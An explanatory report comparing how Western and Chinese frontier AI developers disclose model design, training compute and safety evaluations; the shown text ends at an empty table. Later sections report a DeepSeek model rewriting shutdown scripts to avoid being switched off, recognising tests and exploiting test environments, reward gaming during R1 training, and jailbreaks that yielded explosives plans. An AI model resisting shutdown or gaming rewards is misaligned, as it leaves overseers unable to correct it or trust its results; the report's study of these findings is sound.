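# Disclosure by Western and Chinese developers of frontier AI models, and whether the gap has inverted

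## What AI developers disclose, and what an inverted gap would mean

Disclosure means the information an AI developer makes available about itself or its models, such as how it built a model, what data it used, which dangers it tested for and what it found. Some of this goes only to regulators or outside testers, but most of the debate is about public information. A common claim is that Western developers once published more than their Chinese rivals, but that Chinese developers now publish more.

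Two releases from mid-2026 show why the claim is hard to judge. On 9 June the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair runs to more than 300 pages. It covers tests of whether the model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, how well it breaks into computer systems, and how it handles instructions that attackers hide in the material it reads. More than a hundred pages deal with alignment, or whether the model behaves as its makers intend. The passage on training fills less than a page. In it, Anthropic mentions a proprietary mix of web pages, datasets and machine-generated text, names its web crawler and notes that it removed duplicates, but does not give the size of the model, the amount of data or the computing power. The commentator Mowshowitz writes in *Fable and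 Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the training section of the November card for version 5.2 does not differ meaningfully from earlier ones.

Seven weeks after the June release, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published a technical report on its own flagship, *Kimi K3* (2026), and posted the complete model for anyone to download. The abstract alone gives the model's size (2.8 trillion parameters) and names the main components of its design. Diogenes's study notes on the 47-page report, also titled *Kimi K3*, list the training data, a four-stage schedule for lengthening the text the model can handle from 8,000 tokens to a million, the order of the later training stages, and six repositories of working code. The notes' overview includes only one item about dangerous abilities, an evaluation of the model's skill at cyberattacks.

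Which of the two companies discloses more depends on the kind of information. Moonshot tells an engineer far more about how to build a similar model, while Anthropic tells an official far more about whether a model could help a terrorist. Neither comparison measures disclosure as a whole.

### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, such as Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). There is no official boundary, but the consultancy Counterpoint Research mentions an informal one, a score of 50 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Any fixed score becomes outdated as each new generation of models clears it more easily.

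Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* describes a language model as essentially an enormous collection of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers, called weights, until the model can predict text well. The weights of Hy4 Preview, a model from the Chinese company Tencent, take up 1.56 terabytes on Hugging Face, the website where developers post models. Weights are also called parameters, and the number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. Hy4 Preview has 770 billion, of which 49 billion are active at any moment, as the programmer Willison (2026) noted on its release. The two figures differ because many recent models consist of numerous sub-networks, called experts, and send each piece of text through only a few of them. Kimi K3, for example, uses 16 of its 896 experts.

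Training tokens are the fragments of text, often shorter than a word, that a model processes while it learns. Moonshot reported in *Kimi K2* (2025) that it trained an earlier model on 15.5 trillion tokens. Developers can also disclose a quantity less precisely. Anthropic (2026) summarised the training data of Claude Opus 5 on a form that requires only a range for its size.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that went into training. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gave a figure of 6 × 10²³ operations in 2024 and then gave none in 2025, as Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, pointed out. Outsiders can sometimes work the number out for themselves. A common rule of thumb for language models is

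compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens,

so a developer that publishes the two quantities on the right has more or less published the one on the left. A developer that withholds either of them protects the compute figure as well.

Developers publish these facts in three main kinds of document. A technical report, such as Moonshot's 47-page paper on Kimi K3, describes how a developer designed and trained a model. A system card is released with a model and reports its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, is an example; shorter ones are usually called model cards. A safety framework is a standing policy on which risks a developer tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. One threshold in Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, covers models that could significantly help a person with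 basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says on its transparency website that it treats Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having reached this threshold and therefore runs automated filters that detect and block requests for such help.

A model has open weights when anyone can download its trained parameters, whether or not the data and code are public. Moonshot AI's download page for the successor to K3, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, offers all 2.8 trillion parameters under the company's own licence.

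Technical reports mostly contain technical disclosure, which covers a model's architecture, size, data, compute and training method. System cards and safety frameworks mostly contain safety disclosure, which covers test results, safeguards, risk policies and incidents. But Anthropic's June system card also includes about fifty pages of ordinary capability benchmarks, and Moonshot's technical report includes a cyber evaluation, so counting documents or pages doesn't measure either kind of disclosure well.

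### Openness is not disclosure

A model is open if the public can access at least its weights, whereas disclosure means that the developer publishes information about it. Weights give some information about a model, which is partly why people often treat openness as proof of disclosure. Anyone who downloads Kimi K3 can count its parameters and reconstruct its layers from the files. But the files don't show what text Moonshot collected, how much compute it used, or which safety tests it ran and with what results. Outsiders with enough hardware can run their own safety tests, which is a real advantage of open weights, but their findings don't count as disclosure by the developer.

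Developers of open models still leave much undisclosed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. On the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly Stanford-led scoring of developers, three of the most influential open developers (DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba) averaged 30 points out of 100, against about 41 for all thirteen companies.

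Timing also complicates the comparison, because a developer may release a model before its weights and technical report. When K3 went on sale, Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), promised both for 27 July. The company handled K3.1 Pro in much the same way in October. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, observed that the announcement was a launch post without a technical report, and that "open-weight" described only an intention until the weights arrived. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported their release on 5 November. Anyone scoring the model in the first days after launch would have marked it as closed. The launch post also included safety disclosure, in which the opening example might suggest Moonshot has little interest. It gave a frank account of how the company had measured, and deliberately reduced, the model's ability to write working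 exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw.

### The two groups of developers

The Western developers in this comparison are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which are American, and Mistral, which is French, so "Western" here mostly means American. The Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Moonshot (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM), MiniMax, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu.

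Neither Chinese nor Western developers follow a single policy. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, found that most Chinese labs publish their models' source code and weights. But Alibaba sold access to its large Qwen3-Max without releasing the model. OpenAI keeps its flagship models closed, but it released the weights of a smaller model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025.

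The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. The research group Epoch AI found that every frontier model from 2023 to December 2025 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. The lag has since looked shorter at times. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that open-weight models from all countries lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index in October, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of the newest OpenAI and Google models in that comparison, at 53. Less than three weeks after Kimi K3.1 Pro, Anthropic released Fable 5.2. Some observers expect the lag to widen again. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall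 behind*, Ahmed (2026) wrote of a lag of up to nine months and pointed to export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

A developer with more capable models probably has more dangerous abilities to test for and report, and also more to lose by explaining its methods. If Western and Chinese developers were years apart in capability, that gap might explain nearly all of the difference in what they publish. They are only months apart, so the comparison is reasonable, though not perfectly even.

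### Defining the gap

Let k stand for one kind of information, such as parameter counts or the results of biological-weapons tests, and t for a date. Write W(k,t) for the Western level of disclosure and C(k,t) for the Chinese level, both on the same scale. The disclosure gap is then

G(k,t) = W(k,t) − C(k,t).

The gap is positive when Western developers disclose more and negative when Chinese developers do. The gap for k has inverted between an earlier date t₀ and a later date t₁ if G(k,t₀) > 0 and G(k,t₁) < 0 on the same measure.

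As a hypothetical example, suppose the gap is the share of Western developers that publish the parameter count of their flagship model, minus the share of Chinese developers that do. If five of six Western developers and two of eight Chinese developers publish it at t₀, the gap is 0.83 − 0.25, or +0.58. If two of six and six of eight publish it at t₁, the gap is 0.33 − 0.75, or −0.42, and it has inverted. But if only one of the six Western developers had published it at t₀, the gap would already have been −0.08, and the change to −0.42 would be a growing Chinese lead rather than an inversion. The data from t₁ would be the same in both cases.

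The change in the gap equals the change in W minus the change in C. In the first version of the example, half of the change comes from Western developers disclosing less and half from Chinese developers disclosing more. A change of the same size could come entirely from one side. The gap could invert in any of these ways, and each would need a different explanation.

Proof of inversion therefore has to meet fairly strict conditions. It needs one measure, applied in the same way to both groups at both dates. The Transparency Index cannot supply this on its own, since it first scored Chinese companies in 2025 and changed many of its indicators in the same edition. A survey of what developers publish in 2026, however thorough, gives only G(k,t₁). The comparison also has to match flagships with flagships, at the same interval after release, and take some account of which models are open. Epoch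 AI's table of training compute shows how easily nationality and openness get mixed up. It lists "Unknown" for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both closed and Western, and an estimate marked as confident for DeepSeek-R1, which is open and Chinese. This difference may reflect openness rather than nationality, since OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b also has a confident estimate, while Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max has only a speculative one.

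The definition also explains why the opening puzzle resists an answer. To say which side discloses more overall, one has to add up gaps of different kinds, and so has to decide how much each kind counts. Say the gap is −0.5 for technical disclosure and +0.5 for safety disclosure, and give the technical kind a weight w between 0 and 1. The total is

−0.5w + 0.5(1 − w) = 0.5 − w,

which favours Western developers if w is below one half and Chinese developers if it is above. Two people could agree on every fact and still disagree about the sign.

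### Three views

There are three positions on whether the gap has inverted. The first is that it has, because Western developers have largely stopped explaining how they built their best models, while Chinese developers have started. The second is that it has not, because Western developers still publish more about the dangers of their models and what they do to limit those dangers, which this view considers the most important kind of disclosure. The third is that each kind of information has its own gap G, some positive and some negative, and each with its own history, so there is no single gap to invert.

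## The case that the gap has inverted: model design and training

The case that the gap has inverted begins with China's open models. Luong wrote in March 2026 that China had gone "all in on an open-source approach to AI". Lambert (2026), who builds open models himself, devotes part of his *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* to how China maintains its lead in them. Even Baidu, which once pursued a closed strategy, now releases the weights of some of its flagship models, according to a policy brief from Stanford HAI, Stanford University's AI institute.

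These observations concern openness, which does not by itself establish disclosure. But DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai also publish long technical reports with their weights, and outsiders learn a lot from them. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) notes that Western observers who want to know what goes on inside Alibaba or DeepSeek usually start with the companies' technical papers, and then tries job advertisements as another source. The strongest version of the view is that an engineer who wants to learn how to build a frontier model now has to read Chinese papers, whereas a few years ago she would have read American ones. The claim about the present is easier to check because the papers are public, while the claim about the past depends on the earlier record, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 report of 2023 is a common marker for the Western turn to secrecy.

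### What DeepSeek published about V3

The Hangzhou company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 with the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. These figures are in the abstract, and the rest of the report explains, with equations, how to build a similar model.

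One example is multi-head latent attention, DeepSeek's method for saving memory. A language model normally stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token, which takes up a lot of memory when the text is long. This method compresses the keys and values into one much shorter vector, stores that, and expands it when needed. DeepSeek's report gives the matrices for each step and marks which quantities have to stay in memory.

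DeepSeek also describes how its model routes tokens to experts in enough detail for a competent programmer to implement the method. For each token, the model calculates a score s for each expert. Simply choosing the experts with the highest scores tends to overload a few and leave the others underused. The usual fix is to add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gives each expert a bias b and chooses the experts with the highest s + b. After every training step, it lowers b by a fixed amount for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. The bias affects only the choice of experts, while the weight given to each expert's output still depends on s alone.

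DeepSeek also explained how it ran its hardware, a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips in groups of eight. To save time and memory, it did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than 16-bit ones. In trial runs of about a trillion tokens, the training error stayed within 0.25% of that from 16-bit arithmetic. Its engineers found that the H800 keeps only around 14 bits of precision when it adds up 8-bit products, which caused errors of up to nearly 2% in a test with sums of 4,096 terms. They fixed this by moving the partial sums to more precise circuits after every 128 terms. Nobody could recover this from the weights, and another developer would have learned it only by happening to run into the same problem on an expensive cluster.

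### Working out the compute and the cost

V3's figures are complete enough for an outsider to do the arithmetic. Under the rule of thumb from the previous section, each active parameter costs about six operations per training token: one multiplication and one addition when the model processes the token, and roughly twice as many when the training program works out how to adjust the weights. So

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

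This is a slight underestimate, since the rule ignores the part of the attention arithmetic that grows with the length of the text.

DeepSeek calculated its training cost from GPU hours, each being one chip running for one hour. Initial training took 180,000 GPU hours per trillion tokens, or 2.664 million for 14.8 trillion tokens. Extending the length of text the model can handle took another 119,000, and the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant took 5,000, bringing the total to 2.788 million. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU hour, which gives $5.576 million, the famous "$5.6 million".

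The compute estimate can also be checked against the GPU hours. Dividing 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by 2.664 million hours gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, a believable rate for hardware of this class. If DeepSeek had understated its hours by a factor of ten, the implied rate would have been far too high to believe. This does not prove the figures are accurate, because a developer could also adjust the token count, but a price alone would not allow such a check.

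The $5.6 million is best read as the marginal cost of repeating V3's final training run once someone already knows exactly what to do. People often assume it covers much more. Fortune (2026), for example, recalled V3 and R1 as models that reached frontier-level performance on "a relatively tiny budget". DeepSeek stated that the figure excludes earlier research and the trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. Because it is calculated as chip hours multiplied by a rental price, it also excludes salaries, the acquisition and cleaning of data, and the difference in cost between renting 2,048 chips for two months and owning them. It does not seem to include the training of the R1-series model from which DeepSeek transferred reasoning ability to V3, which would have been a separate expense.

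### R1 and its failures

DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* in January 2025 and later published the work in the journal Nature. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had released the first prominent model of this kind, o1, four months before R1. *DeepSeek-R1* added a detailed public account of how to train one.

The recipe relies on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training reinforces whatever earns a reward. For each question, the model writes 16 answers. A simple program checks whether each is correct and in the required format, and assigns it a reward r. Training then gives every answer an advantage,

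A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group,

and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, the others earn 0, and the format plays no role. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are correct, nothing stands out and the model learns nothing from the question. The method, group relative policy optimization, saves resources compared with the usual alternative.

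DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning to the untuned V3 model, with no human examples of reasoning. Over 10,400 training steps, the model, called R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, but it wrote in a hard-to-read mixture of English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in more stages. It collected a few thousand readable examples, applied reinforcement learning, and used the result to generate and filter about 600,000 reasoning samples. It then added about 200,000 samples on other subjects, retrained the base model on both sets, and ran a second round of reinforcement learning. The paper gives the learning rates, batch sizes and answer lengths. It also discloses problems with the training. A reward for sticking to one language slightly lowered coding scores. In the last round, DeepSeek used a reward based on human preferences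 for only 400 of 1,700 steps, because with longer use the model learned to raise its score without giving better answers.

The expanded version of the paper also has a cost table. Training took about 198 hours on 512 H800 chips for R1-Zero and about 80 hours on the same chips for R1. With 5,000 GPU hours for preparing data, the total is 147,000 GPU hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. This figure also excludes the cost of training V3, the model R1 started from. Including V3's pre-training and context extension brings the total to about $5.9 million on the same assumptions, which still leaves out experiments. Those experiments included work on a 30-billion-parameter model, for which DeepSeek used older A100 chips.

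Developers probably publish their failed attempts less often than anything else. DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning did little for its models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which became repetitive as their answers grew longer, but began to work at 32 billion. Knowing this could keep a small laboratory from spending a year training models that are too small. The threshold can't be strict, though, because the same paper reports that a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics 
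reached 22.3% on a mathematics competition after reinforcement learning, against 7.9% for a conventionally tuned relative.

DeepSeek also described two approaches that it abandoned. In one, it trained a second model to grade each step of the reasoning and not just the final answer. The engineers found it hard to define a step and to judge whether it was right, and the model being trained learned to exploit the grader. They added that the approach might still work for others. Such passages give an incomplete history. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reconstructs the R1 project as a graph of problems, ideas and dead ends, but the dead ends aren't attached to any particular point in the graph, because DeepSeek said only that they occurred "in the early stages", not whether they came before or after R1-Zero.

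### Whether the detail has held up in 2026

DeepSeek released a preview of its next major model in April 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The report covers architecture and method in at least as much detail as its predecessor. It specifies 61 layers, 384 routed experts per layer with six active for each token, the schedule for lowering the learning rate, and the points at which the training texts lengthen from 4,000 tokens to a million.

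DeepSeek was also more open about problems in training. It had described the training of V3 as remarkably stable, but with V4 it ran into spikes in the training error that kept recurring even after it went back to an earlier checkpoint. It traced the spikes to extreme values in the expert layers, which the routing seemed to make worse. One fix was to choose the experts using a slightly older copy of the weights. This adds about 20% to the running time, so the system switches it on only after a spike. The other fix was to cap the extreme values, a technique DeepSeek credited to OpenAI. DeepSeek said that it did not fully understand why either fix works and that it was sharing them so that others could investigate.

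The record is worse on hardware. V3's report identified the training chips and had a section on compute clusters, but V4's table of contents lists no such section. V4's description of the training set-up gives no chip count, GPU hours or cost. DeepSeek said it tested one piece of software, used to run the model's experts efficiently, on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, but this doesn't reveal which chips it used to train V4. Press accounts conflict as a result. Fortune reported that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend processors for training, Gizchina wrote that the company had not disclosed the processors, and ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* judged that the model probably still relied on Nvidia.

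An outsider can still estimate V4-Pro's compute at 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, or about three times V3's. Tripling V3's pre-training hours gives roughly 8 million GPU hours, or $16 million at the old rental price, but this cost estimate holds only if V4 ran on the same chips with the same efficiency, neither of which is disclosed.

Z.ai's report on its February flagship, *GLM-5* (2026), shows that DeepSeek isn't alone in publishing detailed reports. The model has 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. Much of the report's value lies in its negative results, which a company that only wanted to advertise its model would have left out. Z.ai tested ways of handling long texts with less computation on a smaller model. In one, half of the layers could look back only 4,096 tokens. Without further training, the score on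 a long-text benchmark fell from 75 to 7 at 128,000 tokens. With further training on 190 billion tokens, it was still 30 points below the original. When Z.ai chose more carefully which layers to restrict, the score after training was only about 6 points below the original.

The details that are easy to find vary more across Moonshot's reports on its Kimi models. In 2025, the company reported that *Kimi K2* has one trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and named a modified optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) that it credits for a training run without error spikes. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that models handling both text and images do better when a small share of images is mixed in from early on than when images are added late. The abstract of *Kimi K3* gives an active size of 104 billion parameters and claims a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency over K2. According to *Dissecting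 the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, the introduction also describes the company's strategy of spending on a larger model before release, while most open developers had concentrated on techniques applied afterwards.

### What Western documents give

The table applies the rule of thumb to four Chinese models and sets them beside Anthropic's release from June 2026.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
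|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| GLM-5 (February 2026) | 744 billion | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April 2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) | no figure | no figure | no figure | no estimate possible |

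Anthropic's system card omits the numbers and does not describe the architecture. The November card adds nothing of substance about training, according to Mowshowitz.

System cards are for risks and shouldn't be expected to give the number of layers, but developers of the leading closed models don't seem to publish it elsewhere either. Epoch AI's table of training compute, which isn't limited to system cards, also has no figure for Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro.

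The evidence on OpenAI is older. DeepSeek's table comparing R1 with its rivals begins with rows for architecture, active parameters and total parameters. DeepSeek filled these in for its own two models but left dashes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1, all of which date from 2024. A dash shows only that DeepSeek had no figure it was willing to print. Neither the dashes nor Epoch AI's entry for Gemini establishes what the 2026 system cards for GPT and Gemini contain on each item, so the Western evidence is strongest for Anthropic. Anthropic and the three Chinese developers differ about as much as they could in what they disclose about size, architecture, token counts and training method.

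### What other developers did with the reports

The reports are more than publicity, because competitors build on them, sometimes within months. Kimi K2 and GLM-5 both use DeepSeek's latent attention, and Z.ai's account of adopting it for GLM-5 shows how much more a report can convey than the weights do.

Z.ai found that latent attention performed worse than an older design in its own set-up, scoring 48.9 against 53.3 on a reasoning benchmark. It traced the problem to its optimizer and made up more than half of the difference by having the optimizer handle each attention head (one of the parallel units that compare tokens) separately. It then noticed that DeepSeek had chosen the number of heads to suit the H800 chip. Z.ai wanted to run its model on other chips, so it cut the number by a third and made each head larger. Z.ai could have learned the number of heads from V3's weights, but not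 why DeepSeek chose it.

Z.ai also adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention, in which the model uses only the most relevant earlier tokens. DeepSeek had used 943.7 billion tokens to convert a model to this design. Z.ai publicly reported that 20 billion were enough, so the next developer can start from the method that needs less training. In a third case, Z.ai improved a DeepSeek technique for guessing several tokens at once. With four guessing steps, GLM-5 advanced an average of 2.76 tokens at a time, compared with 2.55 for DeepSeek's model.

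*SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes how outside researchers retrained all the parameters of the V4 models on a Huawei supercomputer. DeepSeek itself used 800,000 samples generated with R1 to train smaller models built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, and released those too. In its experiment, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's samples solved 72.6% of the competition problems, while a model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning instead solved 47.0%. Developers with modest budgets therefore had reason to try training on a stronger model's samples first.

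Most of the borrowers in these examples are Chinese, so the examples can't show that American developers have learned as much. They may well have, but a company that publishes nothing about its architecture also conceals whose ideas are in it. Ideas have also passed from American to Chinese developers, as when DeepSeek adopted the cap on extreme values from OpenAI.

### The missing data and code

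The most serious objection to this view is that Chinese developers withhold their training data, which matters most. None of the sixteen open releases in Mozilla's August 2026 review included a data recipe. The claim that DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU hours to train has passed a consistency check, but nobody can replicate it by retraining the model from scratch without the data.

DeepSeek publishes little about its data. In the V4 report, it lists kinds of material (web pages, mathematics, code, long documents) and says it gave special weight to scientific papers and filtered out mass-produced machine text. For V3, it described the data as plain web pages and e-books, and acknowledged that some of the pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, part of the 2025 Transparency Index, gave the company zero on all ten indicators about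 where its collected and human-made data came from. The scorers could not tell, for instance, whether DeepSeek had gathered the e-books itself or taken them from an existing collection. DeepSeek did earn points for disclosing the sources and purpose of its machine-generated data and the methods and aims of its data processing, but not for disclosing how it carried out that processing.

The evidence on code is more mixed. With V4, DeepSeek released a program called MegaMoE that runs the experts' calculations while data moves between chips. In DeepSeek's tests, this method sped up ordinary use of the model by 50% to 73%. Such components are useful to anyone who runs a similar model, but they fall some way short of the complete software and data needed to repeat the training.

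Mozilla's review refutes the claim that Chinese developers are fully transparent about training, but the gap could still have inverted if they disclose more than Western developers do. Data recipes don't show such an inversion, because Anthropic doesn't publish one for Claude either, so disclosure is near zero on both sides. Anthropic does disclose more on one small item, the name of its web crawler, which lets website owners recognise and block it. When someone asked on DeepSeek's public code page what its crawler was called, nobody answered.

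Complete disclosure is possible, and its best examples are mostly Western. Lambert lists the reports on Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and on three generations of Olmo, an American model, as fully open. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, points to a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code together. None of these developers is among the frontier companies compared here, so their disclosures don't change the comparison between flagship models, but they do narrow the claim that the gap has inverted. That claim is well supported for size, architecture and training method, less well supported for hardware and cost, about which DeepSeek has disclosed less since V3, and almost unsupported for the origin of the training data.

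## The case that it has not inverted: safety tests and risk policies

The Chinese technical reports contain little about what could happen if someone misused the models. People who think the gap has not inverted consider this a more serious omission than missing design details, because few readers will ever train a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, while anyone might suffer from a cyberattack or an epidemic that a model helped cause. Safety disclosure is also harder to replace, because only the developer is sure of having access to the model before release. If it doesn't disclose what it tested and found, outsiders have to start from scratch once the model is already in use. Open weights make the omission more serious, because a developer can't recall files that people have downloaded.

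The news site tech360.tv reported that AI experts considered Chinese companies less outspoken about risks than American ones. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, graded nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) and ranked four American companies above every Chinese one. But the institute called inadequate safety a global rather than regional problem, and it gave failing grades to one company each from the United States, China and Europe.

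### Safety results for 857 Chinese releases

SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies (Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun) released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results specific to the model for 31 of them (3.6%), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. Only nine models (1.1%) had such results by the day of launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models. For the other 13, the companies presumably published something about safety but no result tied to the model.

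The launch-day figure is the more worrying one for open models. In 22 of the 31 cases, the results came out when people could already use the model and, if its weights were open, had probably copied them. Such results can still help a company decide whether to adopt the model, but they come too late for anyone who wanted to argue against its release.

All 857 models in the count are Chinese, so it provides no Western figure for comparison. It also pools nearly six years of releases and weights minor variants the same as flagships, so a recent improvement would barely change the result. If all nine companies had published thorough results with their latest flagship, that would have added at most nine releases, or about one percentage point.

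Still, the finding that Chinese developers rarely publish safety results would hold even if the count were imprecise. If SemiAnalysis had missed as many results as it found, the share would rise only to 7.2%. Whether Western developers do better is a separate question, and the best evidence on it is the documents themselves and the institute's grades.

### What the safety documents contain

The Future of Life Institute grades companies on six aspects of risk assessment, which give a fair idea of what full safety disclosure would cover. Its reviewers look for tests of dangerous abilities, serious attempts to draw those abilities out, since a carelessly tested model looks safer than it is, and uplift trials, which compare what people can do with and without a model's help. They also check whether independent experts reviewed the company's tests, whether outsiders tested the model before release,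 and whether the company pays people who report security flaws.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covers much of this. The institute's reviewers considered evidence only up to 3 June 2026, six days before that card came out, so their verdict applies to earlier cards. They praised Anthropic's tests of whether its models could do AI research on their own or would scheme, meaning pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. The reviewers rated OpenAI slightly higher on risk assessment overall because it ran a broader set of tests and used a wider variety of outside testers.

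Some of the Western results are alarming. The institute recounts tests in which Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of unknown flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser, then wrote working exploits for them without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run. Publishing such results advertises the product as well as warning the public, but software makers and officials can still use the information.

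DeepSeek's safety evaluation of R1 is much narrower, and DeepSeek published it only with the Nature version of the R1 paper, about eight months after releasing the model. Fang Liang, an expert member of China's AI Industry Alliance, told reporters that the paper gave more "granular" details of DeepSeek's testing, according to tech360.tv. The tests included red-teaming based on an Anthropic framework, with testers trying to make the model produce harmful speech.

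DeepSeek rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, roughly level with OpenAI's May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and as better when its external filters were running. It also candidly acknowledged that a jailbreak, a prompt designed to bypass a model's refusals, could lead R1 to produce plans for making explosives, and that stronger reasoning made such plans more feasible. But tests of harmful speech mostly measure how often a model refuses, and provide little evidence of how much it could contribute to a weapons project once someone has bypassed its refusals.

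### An outside assessment of DeepSeek V4

The fullest Chinese counterpart to a Western system card is *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI. Concordia tested DeepSeek's flagship model for cyberattack assistance, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. It compared the model with the earlier April version of V4 Pro and with GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

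Concordia AI did the testing and wrote the report, which DeepSeek commissioned and paid for. The two companies agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the results, and DeepSeek had no right to review, revise or veto the findings. Since DeepSeek arranged for an assessment on these terms, it is reasonable to credit DeepSeek with the disclosure.

The tests measure a model's abilities separately from what users can get it to do. The results on ability were fairly reassuring. In all five areas, V4 Pro was less capable of causing harm than the best closed model and the best open one. It can help a user find and exploit software flaws, but it can't carry out a complete attack on a live target unaided. It beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks and could help people troubleshoot laboratory work or interpret DNA and protein sequences. It also showed substantial knowledge of chemistry,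 though at least one other model tested showed more.

The results on safeguards were worse. When testers adapted their jailbreaks to the model's responses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. DeepSeek can run external filters, called guardrails, around the model on its own servers. These raised the scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain for biological risks. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without those filters. The model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them.

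Concordia AI urged caution about some of these numbers because the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, especially in tests of shutdown resistance and misaligned behaviour. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual or treat it as a game, so the 40% could be too high or too low. The model also tended to look for answers directly, or to exploit weaknesses in the test environment, instead of solving problems in the normal way.

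This has one advantage over a Western system card, which is that DeepSeek gave up control over Concordia AI's conclusions, whereas Anthropic decides what goes into its own card. But Concordia AI had only black-box access, so it could only send the model prompts and study the answers. It could not learn about earlier versions of the model, problems during training or how DeepSeek's staff used the model before release, all of which a developer can report. Its findings also came too late to inform the decision to release that version, since the "0813" in the model's name points to 13 August and Concordia AI published its report in late November.

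### The AI Safety Index

For its July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute used 37 indicators in six areas. Its staff collected public material, such as model cards and research papers, and answers to a questionnaire sent to the companies. Seven experts, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, then graded each company in each area against an absolute standard. They could weight the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their scores on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

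| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
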